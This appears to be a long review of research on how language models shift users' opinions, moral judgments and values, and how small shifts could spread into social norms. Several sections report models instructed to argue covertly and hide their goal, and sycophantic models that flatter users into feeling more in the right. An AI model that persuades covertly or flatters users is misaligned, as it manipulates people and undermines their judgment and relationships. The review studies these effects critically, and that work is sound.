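Wording can also affect norms by changing what people appear to believe. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict writers' traits from their text, then applied it to versions that models had polished. Although the writers' views had not changed, the software now tended to predict stronger moral concerns and more often labelled the writers Democrats, even when they were Republicans. If human readers make similar mistakes, they could misjudge what their neighbours think and so form the wrong normative expectations.

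## How writing and talking with a model shifts opinions

Researchers can test whether a model changes people's opinions as well as their wording by giving some people a biased model, giving others an ordinary one or none, and asking everyone for their opinions. Results vary widely. The opinions of people who wrote one short essay with a biased autocomplete tool shifted by nearly an eighth of the opinion scale, while those of people who spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against them hardly changed.

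### Writing beside a biased autocomplete tool

The autocomplete research began with Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short statement on whether social media is good or bad for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held its view. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. The model produces one opinion more often than another, users write it down, and other people read it, without anyone composing a message for the public.

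*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. As some of them typed, an AI writing assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, their views were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those of people who had written alone.

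The second experiment had a stronger design, because the researchers had recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the tool completed the sentence with a claim that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the suggested ones, while the control group did not move.

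Few of them noticed. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and a majority completely rejected the idea that the tool had influenced them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A one-sided autocomplete tool is hard to classify as either, because writers can see each reason it suggests but don't realize that it never suggests reasons for the other side.

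The usual explanation is that people come to believe what they have written, and psychologists have several accounts of how that could happen. Someone who has just written that testing is fair may feel uncomfortable holding a different view and adjust it to fit (cognitive dissonance). Someone who was never sure what they thought may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception). Or writing about one side may simply leave that side's points fresh in memory when the survey starts (biased scanning). The effect of biased scanning would probably fade soonest.

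The main evidence that writing matters comes from another group in the first experiment, who read the tool's arguments as a static list before they wrote. Their opinions moved less than those of the autocomplete group. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased view into their own text. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because autocomplete suggestions keep appearing and continue the sentence in progress, while the list is read once. Conversation is also more persuasive than static text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message, even though participants were not writing essays in support of the model's position.

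About 30% of participants in the first autocomplete experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions still shifted. Seeing the suggestions may have been enough to shift them, or it may have done so by leading participants to write more one-sidedly in their own words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

The researchers expected warnings to help, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the tool's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions. It is unknown why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning has to appear next to the suggestion, while the person is writing. Another possible explanation is that people who are told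 of a bias look for outrageous claims, so they see no reason to discount a sensible sentence about the Eighth Amendment.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

These studies all measured opinions shortly after a task the researchers had assigned. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, a custom-built chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. People in the second group used the chatbot without this modification. People in the third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

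Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

People drawn from the same pool readily shifted their opinions when a chatbot discussed the topic with them directly. This makes the covert chatbot's small effect much more informative, because it can't be explained by saying that nobody changes their mind on this topic.

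If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two group averages would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could reduce that to perhaps 0.05. By this rough calculation, the true effect of the covert chatbot could be zero or more than twice the estimate of 0.034, but even the upper end is far below 0.36.

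Velez and two colleagues, including Joshua Kalla, conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Kalla had also worked on such experiments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le surveyed 19,145 people in experiments and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

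### Why the results are so far apart

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, and then has to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this division to chatbots. In its simplest form it gives

average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

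In survey experiments, the first factor is close to 1 because participants have agreed to have the conversation. In the field, it depends on whether people bring the subject up. Suppose a covert argument worked as well as the open conversation on anyone who encountered it. The eight-week result would then follow if about 9% of the group had encountered one, since 0.09 × 0.36 is roughly 0.03. It would also follow if everyone had encountered the argument and it had moved each of them by only 0.034.

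These two explanations have different implications for norms. If the effect was small because people had little exposure to the arguments, we can infer little from it about subjects they raise with chatbots all the time, such as how to word an email to a boss or whether to move for a partner's job. If people heard the arguments and weren't persuaded, a model's lean may have little effect even on those subjects. Both explanations are probably partly right. Few people have much reason to discuss one particular economic policy with a chatbot, and those who do may want something else, such as help with a spreadsheet or a summary of the news.

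Fading explains some of the gap but not most of it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect fades steadily at that rate and the covert arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks, a little under half of their total effect would remain at the end. Fading could therefore reduce an effect of 0.07 to 0.034, but not one of 0.36.

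*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points relative to a non-political chat, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

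These results measure the ability to persuade someone who has agreed to sit through a conversation, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers traced the AI systems' advantage to the length and speed of their replies, which averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the AI was held to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Because the advantage depends on people reading long, fact-filled replies about a single policy, it is of limited use in a passing remark to someone who asked about something else.

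Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if campaigns and intelligence agencies now had access to superhuman persuaders, we should see the results, and we don't. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are already swinging many voters by 10 or 20 points, but a weaker reason to doubt that they push opinion slightly in the same direction across hundreds of millions of conversations, because an effect that small could easily go unnoticed.

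The tasks differ too. A chatbot can't make anyone debate economic policy, as Velez and colleagues rightly note, whereas an autocomplete tool offers words whenever the user types, on any subject, and the user must at least ignore them. A woman writing to her sister about why she is turning down a promotion would see suggestions throughout the message. The field experiment did not test this route, and the autocomplete experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether the shift lasts or whether repeated exposure adds to it.

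Finally, the covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. Even if it had worked very well, the average opinion might not have changed. A shared bias, by contrast, pushes all users in the same direction. Some users will already half agree with it, and they may resist less than people hearing a case against their own view, and they also have less far to move.

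### Models that nobody set up to persuade

Researchers told both the autocomplete tool and the covert chatbot to take sides, so the half point and the 0.034 standard deviations are not estimates of b, the push that an ordinary model's shared bias gives its users. An ordinary model is less biased on any one question, so a single session with it would presumably shift opinions less than a session with the autocomplete tool. But it is biased on far more questions, and people use it for years.

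*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing the ordinary case. Participants either had no conversation with a model, talked with one in its default state, or talked with one explicitly instructed to argue a side. The instructions sharply increased persuasion. The default model had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that had been set in advance as meaningful.

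This is reassuring about single conversations, but less so about the combined effect of many, because a push as large as the one in the example of the couples, 0.05 standard deviations, can be too small for a persuasion researcher to care about. An experiment that compares the averages of two groups needs about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a push of that size. Measuring everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce the number, but most studies of chatbot persuasion would still be too small.

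A model can also change minds without being told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the model offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the instruction. The result did differ when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

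So the facts a model supplies seem to matter more than whether anyone has asked it to persuade. That may also explain why the natural model had no detectable effect on political views. The facts about a conspiracy theory mostly support one side, while an ordinary answer to a political question may mention considerations on both. If so, how much a model's default answers influence opinion depends on how one-sided their selection of facts and considerations is.

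### Telling people what the model is trying to do

Warnings about autocomplete failed, but the effect of transparency depends on what people learn from it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested that kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who each had a short conversation with a chatbot arguing for a policy. They used 60 issues on which earlier research had found people fairly easy to persuade.

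Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third version quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, and this cut the shift to 6.3 points.

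People who had seen the instructions also reported arguing back more. Experiments in Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, suggest why this could matter. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and were persuaded more. This may not hold for every subject. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on conspiracy beliefs in which dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

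Disclosing intent does not always work either. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the disclosure could have weakened the effect by as much as 6 points, so this result may conflict less with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's than it seems to. The notices also differed. Theirs said that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, which is more alarming than saying that it will make a case, and they can't tell which part of the disclosure made people harder to persuade.

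Incidental influence is harder to disclose. A developer whose model is biased by accident has no persuasive purpose or secret instruction to reveal. It could tell users about the bias, but only if it had measured it. The closest test of such a notice is the warning that the autocomplete tool was biased, which made no difference.

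## How talking with a model shifts moral judgments and values

Many people have no settled view on fracking or standardized testing, so it may be unsurprising that an autocomplete tool can shift their opinions. Moral judgments could be harder to shift, but that depends on exactly what is meant to change.

A verdict is a judgment about one case, such as "he was wrong to ask her to give up the promotion" in the earlier example of the couple with the job offer. Active values are the considerations that weigh most while someone is deciding, such as ambition on the day the offer arrives. A lasting ranking of values is the order of importance a person brings to most decisions, as when someone puts family before career year after year. A single new fact can change a verdict without changing the person's values. Rahman and colleagues point out that a person's ranking usually changes slowly, over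 years, whereas active values respond to the situation and best predict the choice a person makes at that moment.

### Models told only to help people think

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is close to ordinary use because nobody told the models to push people in any direction. In it, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas posted online, wrote advice on each, and answered questions about their own values after each one. One dilemma, almost the same as the couple's, involves a better-paid, more senior job in another city and a partner who likes the city where they live now.

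Participants considered the first and last dilemmas without AI. For the middle one, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The chat prompt described the model as a thinking partner, named no values and barred it from recommending anything.

The values questionnaire, called the PVQ-RR, consists of 57 short portraits of people. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Each round used a different 19 portraits, so participants couldn't just repeat their earlier answers. The ratings give scores for four broad values: openness to change (OC), which covers independence and novelty; self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power; conservation (CO), which covers security and tradition; and self-transcendence (ST), which covers care for other people and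 for nature. Some people give everything a high rating, so the researchers subtracted each person's average from their scores. They then calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

where the weights are the numbers of portraits behind each score. A positive result means that personal interests currently count for more than relations with others.

All four groups started on the social side of zero. After the conversations, the three groups that had used a model had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further toward personal focus than the readers had (d = 0.37 to 0.51), which put their averages on the personal side. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, as participants gave more weight to achievement and power. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points, so they did not report caring much less about others.

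The effect had disappeared by the end of the next task, which took about six minutes. The differences from the readers were then between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. The shift may wear off in minutes. But the last task also involved a new dilemma, so the shift could instead be tied to the dilemma that participants had discussed, and might return when they thought about it again. Even a brief shift can have permanent results if people make a major decision while it lasts. For example, a couple who accept the job while they give ambition more weight than usual will still have moved house after the shift has passed.

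These effects are seven to ten times the 0.05 standard deviations assumed for the million couples. But they were measured with a values questionnaire, and the researchers did not score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the conversations led more participants to advise taking the job.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the models' individualist bias. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and a live model could raise new considerations, while the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. Someone who spent the extra minutes discussing the job offer with a friend might also have ended up thinking more about their career. The models' shared bias would explain why the shift was so similar for all three, but longer reflection could also explain it.

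Although participants moved in the same direction, they did not become detectably more alike in their advice or in how they ordered the four values. In the formula for the couples, this corresponds to a change in b that leaves the spread of e*ᵢ* roughly the same. Each person's advice resembled what their own model had told them more than what the same model had told someone else about the same dilemma. By the last round, people who had used a model did vary less in how sharply they separated their more important values from their less important ones. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest convergence.

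### Judging one's own quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The researchers modified one version of the model to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to be less agreeable. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked with the other version. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

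Here participants were judging their own behaviour, and the model's tendency to agree was enough to change their judgments. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, similarly found that opinions shifted even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

The choice of comparison matters, though. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the earlier study, compared an agreeable model with a neutral one that set out several perspectives and took no side. Among 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the agreeable model did not lead people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues had compared the agreeable model with one that often withheld its endorsement, so some of the one-point gap may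 have come from the less agreeable model making people doubt themselves. The questions also differed, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. The agreeable model had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one (d = 0.01). But its users became nearly as inclined to take personal questions to it as to close friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with others (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If this leads people to consult their friends less, they will have fewer chances to hear that they are being unfair.

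### Models told to change moral judgments

Teng and colleagues asked 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong and 23 years old on average, to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and covertly tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

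Both kinds of argument shifted average ratings in the intended direction. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Only 26 people contributed to these figures, because many had not rated any of the relevant acts below 5. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Average ratings did not change significantly after small talk.

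The rule for choosing which way the chatbot pushed each person makes the two-week result harder to interpret. A person who rates an act 9 in a severe mood will probably rate it lower next time, whoever they talk to in between, and someone who rates it 2 will probably rate it higher. This regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot did.

To check for this, the researchers looked separately at acts in the small-talk condition whose ratings had started above 5. Those ratings had not changed significantly right after the conversation, so the immediate effect of the persuasion looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, they fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady, so the gap between the two narrowed. Teng and colleagues describe their effect as strengthening over time, but it seems safer to conclude that some of it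 lasted, and that the experiment shows only roughly how much.

Because the comparison chatbot made small talk, the study doesn't show whether an evenhanded discussion of the manager would also have drawn extreme ratings toward the middle, just by mentioning things the participant hadn't considered. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. This is indirect evidence at best, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

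The chatbot had much less effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the people in the stories. There was a small overall effect straight after the conversations, but it had disappeared two weeks later. When the researchers analysed the two directions of persuasion separately, the only significant change was a delayed rise in preferred punishment after arguments for strictness. The effect on punishment may have been smaller because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. The difference matters for norms because people could come to think favouritism less wrong but still punish managers for it just as harshly, leaving managers with almost as much reason to avoid it as before.

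Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to move people toward a moral theory. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, here the view that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. They set up another to argue from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. In the first of two experiments, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

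The researchers scored the answers with a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski developed, called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act prevents something worse, so a utilitarian accepts the act and a deontologist rejects it. In the other ten, the harm is not worth its benefits, and both reject it. Let U be the probability that a person judges by consequences, and D the probability that they reject harm on principle when they are not judging by consequences. Then

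P(reject a harm that is not worthwhile) = U + (1 − U) · D

P(reject a worthwhile harm) = (1 − U) · D

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives U, and dividing the lower line by 1 − U gives D. For example, a person who rejects nine of ten harms that are not worthwhile and five of ten that are has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83. Separate scores let researchers tell whether someone has become more concerned about consequences or less bothered by causing harm.

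Each model raised the score it argued for by about one standard deviation and did not significantly change the other score. Two weeks later, about 72% of the rise in D and 81% of the rise in U remained. The experiment had no group without a model, but everyone took the same test three times, so practice alone can't explain why a different score rose in each group.

A more serious problem is that the study used the same dilemmas each time. Someone who remembers judging a particular sacrifice wrong may well give the same answer two weeks later without having become more deontological about other matters. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the influence of memory. They may be right, but new dilemmas would have been a better test.

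Their second experiment did include new questions. It assigned 274 Americans to one of the two models or to no model and, after the dilemmas, asked for their views on 11 proposed policies. People who had talked with the deontological model again had higher D scores than those who had used no model (d = 0.77). The researchers estimate that this increase reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies, including abortion rights and torture of terrorists. For abortion rights, the estimated reduction was 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are wary of doing wrong see a new policy as an act they would be responsible for, and keeping the old one as a way to avoid that responsibility. If so, a model that argues from moral rules could slow changes in law whatever their political direction.

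However, the policy figures are indirect effects, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the model's effect on D by the association between D and support for the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first number but not the second. Religious participants, for example, might have higher D scores and also be more opposed to abortion. The calculation would then attribute to the model a change in policy views that it had not caused.

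The conversations were also unusual in that participants went through 20 dilemmas in a row with a model that always argued from the same theory. In the first experiment, they averaged about 49 exchanges each. A commercial chatbot with a slight lean would put far less pressure on users.

### Early experiments with the trolley problem

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's answers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes said yes and sometimes no. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking for the participant's own judgment. In one version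 of the problem, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge. Of the participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger if it had advised the sacrifice, and 25% if it had advised against it. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

The analysis covered only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice probably paid more attention to it, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

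In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the same researchers investigated why ChatGPT's advice was influential. They removed the reasons from its answers and found that the advice alone was just as influential. With advice alone, 77% approved of pushing the stranger when advised to and 23% when advised not to, compared with 70% and 27% when the answers included reasons. Advice attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor" had similar effects. The researchers conclude that people find a dilemma uncomfortable and welcome any way out of it.

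In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that about a third of 130 Japanese participants reversed their verdict on a trolley dilemma after reading ChatGPT's case against it. Participants who had been less confident were more likely to reverse. No group judged the dilemma twice without a counterargument, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced many decisions about as much as expert advice did, but that decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence.

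Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. People who reverse a judgment because of one unexplained sentence probably never held it firmly, so these results are weak evidence about how easily a model could change the moral views that people feel sure of.

### Whether a lasting ranking of values has moved

People's verdicts have changed whether or not the model was instructed to persuade them, but only experiments in which the model argued for one side have shown the change lasting two weeks. Active values have changed without an instruction to persuade, and that change lasted minutes. None of these experiments has shown that talking with a model changes a person's lasting ranking of values. The nearest evidence is the change in D and U, which reflect more than a view about one case because they summarize 20 verdicts. But participants had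 already discussed the dilemmas used to calculate those scores.

People's rankings of their values can change in principle. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments that try to change people's values, describes values as relatively stable but not immutable. Rahman and colleagues cite one 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. However, that exercise was designed to encourage people to care more about others, and a model with a slight lean is not designed to do this.

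Repeated use might change people's values even when the influence isn't aimed at changing them. Someone who takes every difficult decision to a chatbot could make many of them while giving achievement a little more weight than usual, and through self-perception might come to value it more. It is equally possible that users get used to the model and the effect shrinks. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months and measure their values on days when they had not used a chatbot. The three-week trial of agreeable models shows that repeated use can be studied in this way, but it measured humility and relationships, not how people rank their values.

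## How small individual changes could become a shared norm

The simplest way to estimate the effect on a population is to shift everyone's opinion by the same small amount and count how many people cross the threshold for supporting a view. Suppose that opinions on some question follow a bell curve, and that every adult in a country shifts in the same direction by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). That is the effect of eight weeks of covert argument in the field experiment by Velez, Kalla and a colleague. The table shows how support would change from different starting levels.

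| Share who hold the view | Share after the shift | Growth of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.4% | 3% |
| 24% | 25.1% | 4% |
| 2.3% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 0.13% | 0.15% | 12% |

An opinion that half the population holds gains about 1.4 percentage points, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would probably miss. A view that only 2.3% hold gains 0.2 points, but its supporters increase by about 8%, because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its ends. This could matter for norms if people with unusual views are the first to act on them. In the example of the couples, these people might be the few who would take a job in another city whatever their friends thought.

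The table assumes that everyone shifts in the same direction. The chatbot in the field experiment argued against each user's own view, so its actual effect would pull both ends of the curve toward the middle, and a group of 2.3% at either end would shrink to about 2.1%. The 0.034 is only an example of a small effect. The table also assumes that every adult uses the model. If only half did and the others were unaffected, each gain would be half as large.

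### Thresholds and tipping points

Counting people this way implies that a small push produces a small change, but norms may not work like that, because what one person does depends on what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which uses a riot as its main example, the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too.

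A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

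*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states the general condition. Everyone joins only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have a threshold of L or less. The changed group fails this condition at L = 1. If the gap were at 60 instead, 60 people would join and the rest would stay out.

At the nurse's hospital, the behaviour might be moving away for a promotion, and each nurse's threshold would be how many colleagues must move before she does. A slight push from a language model could lower one cautious nurse's threshold from 2 to 1, closing the gap in the thresholds and changing what the whole ward does. On another ward, where the gap is elsewhere, the same push might have no effect. A survey of the nurses' opinions would show almost no difference between the two wards.

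The example depends on people following their thresholds exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko tested what happens when they don't. They gave each person the following probability of joining in each round:

P(join) = 1 / (1 + e^(s·(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already taking part, both in percent. The parameter s sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With s = 0.2, one of the paper's values, a person with threshold 2 has about a 45% chance of joining when only one person has acted, so the gap that stopped the riot is hardly an obstacle.

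In their simulations, this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability that Granovetter had found. It also let some groups, especially large ones, start moving without anyone willing to go first. The results depended less on who happened to be in the group and more on how much its members wanted the change. One nurse's decision is therefore less likely to tip the ward, but a slight push on everybody is more likely to have some effect.

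These results are about simulated people, but *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested tipping points with real people. Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 people who earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on a norm, people working for the researchers pushed for an alternative. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, these minorities failed when they were 17%, 19% or 21% of the group, but quickly changed what the others did when they were 25%.

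A convention can survive a minority of one size and be overturned by a slightly larger one. If the 25% tipping point applied to a whole country, the shift in the table would move a minority of 24% just past it but leave a minority of 2.3% far below. But the figure probably doesn't transfer to norms about marriage or careers. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting. In their experiment, everyone in a group could interact with everyone else, and participants were paid to agree and had no moral reason to prefer one convention. The minority was also committed to its alternative throughout, whereas a chatbot user who now leans slightly toward taking the job may yield as soon as their family disagrees.

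### Models that stand between people

A model can also influence people who never consult it, by editing what their friends write. Besides measuring the bias in such edits, Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out how it could spread through a social network. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which other researchers have tested in experiments with people. Each person *i* has an opinion x*ᵢ* between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and repeatedly updates it:

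new x*ᵢ* = λ · (starting x*ᵢ*) + (1 − λ) · (average opinion that *i*'s contacts appear to hold)

The number λ is the person's stubbornness, meaning the weight they keep giving to their starting opinion. The average counts some contacts more than others, depending on their influence. Without AI, contacts appear to hold the opinions they really hold. With AI editing, each opinion x appears as

(1 − k) · x + k · ν

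where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral and k is how strongly it pulls posts toward that position. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and never changes its mind.

Let B be the average change that one round of editing makes to people's starting opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the average opinion eventually shifts by

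B · (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)·k)

For example, if opinions range from 0 to 100 and B is 2 points, λ is 0.3 and k is 0.05, the average moves by 1.4 points in the first round because people give 70% of the weight to what they read. Their next posts start from these changed opinions and the AI edits them again, which adds about 0.9 points. The round after that adds about 0.6, and the total approaches 4.2 points, about twice B. If people are more stubborn (λ = 0.6), the total is only 1.3 points, less than B. When the edits are weak, the network amplifies the bias only if people give less than about half of the weight to their starting opinions.

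Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on part of the real Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They based the simulated edits on a Gemma model's edits to real posts. When 60% of users had the model edit all their posts, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the highest ratio among the populations they tried. The shift itself was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the model favoured the slightly smaller side.

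The simulation took its network and edits from real data but used equations to represent people. These simulated people took every edited post at face value, and no news events or traditional media could sway them in another direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that only a large study of users on a real platform could measure the effect directly. LinkedIn has since discontinued its button for improving posts, one of the paper's main examples, after more than two years of use.

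Edited posts could affect a norm even if nobody's own opinion changed. If the edits make the nurse's friends sound keener on ambitious careers than they are, she will misjudge what they expect, and her mistaken belief will support the new norm as much as a true one would.

### Outputs that return as training data

Sourati and colleagues warn of a longer loop that runs through the training of later models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of how such a loop could entrench a false belief.

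In their main example, N − 1 people and one AI are estimating an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making their own noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which has learned its answer from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *c* the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

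(N − 1) · a · c > 1

the echo grows faster than new evidence comes in, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. If the product is below 1, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

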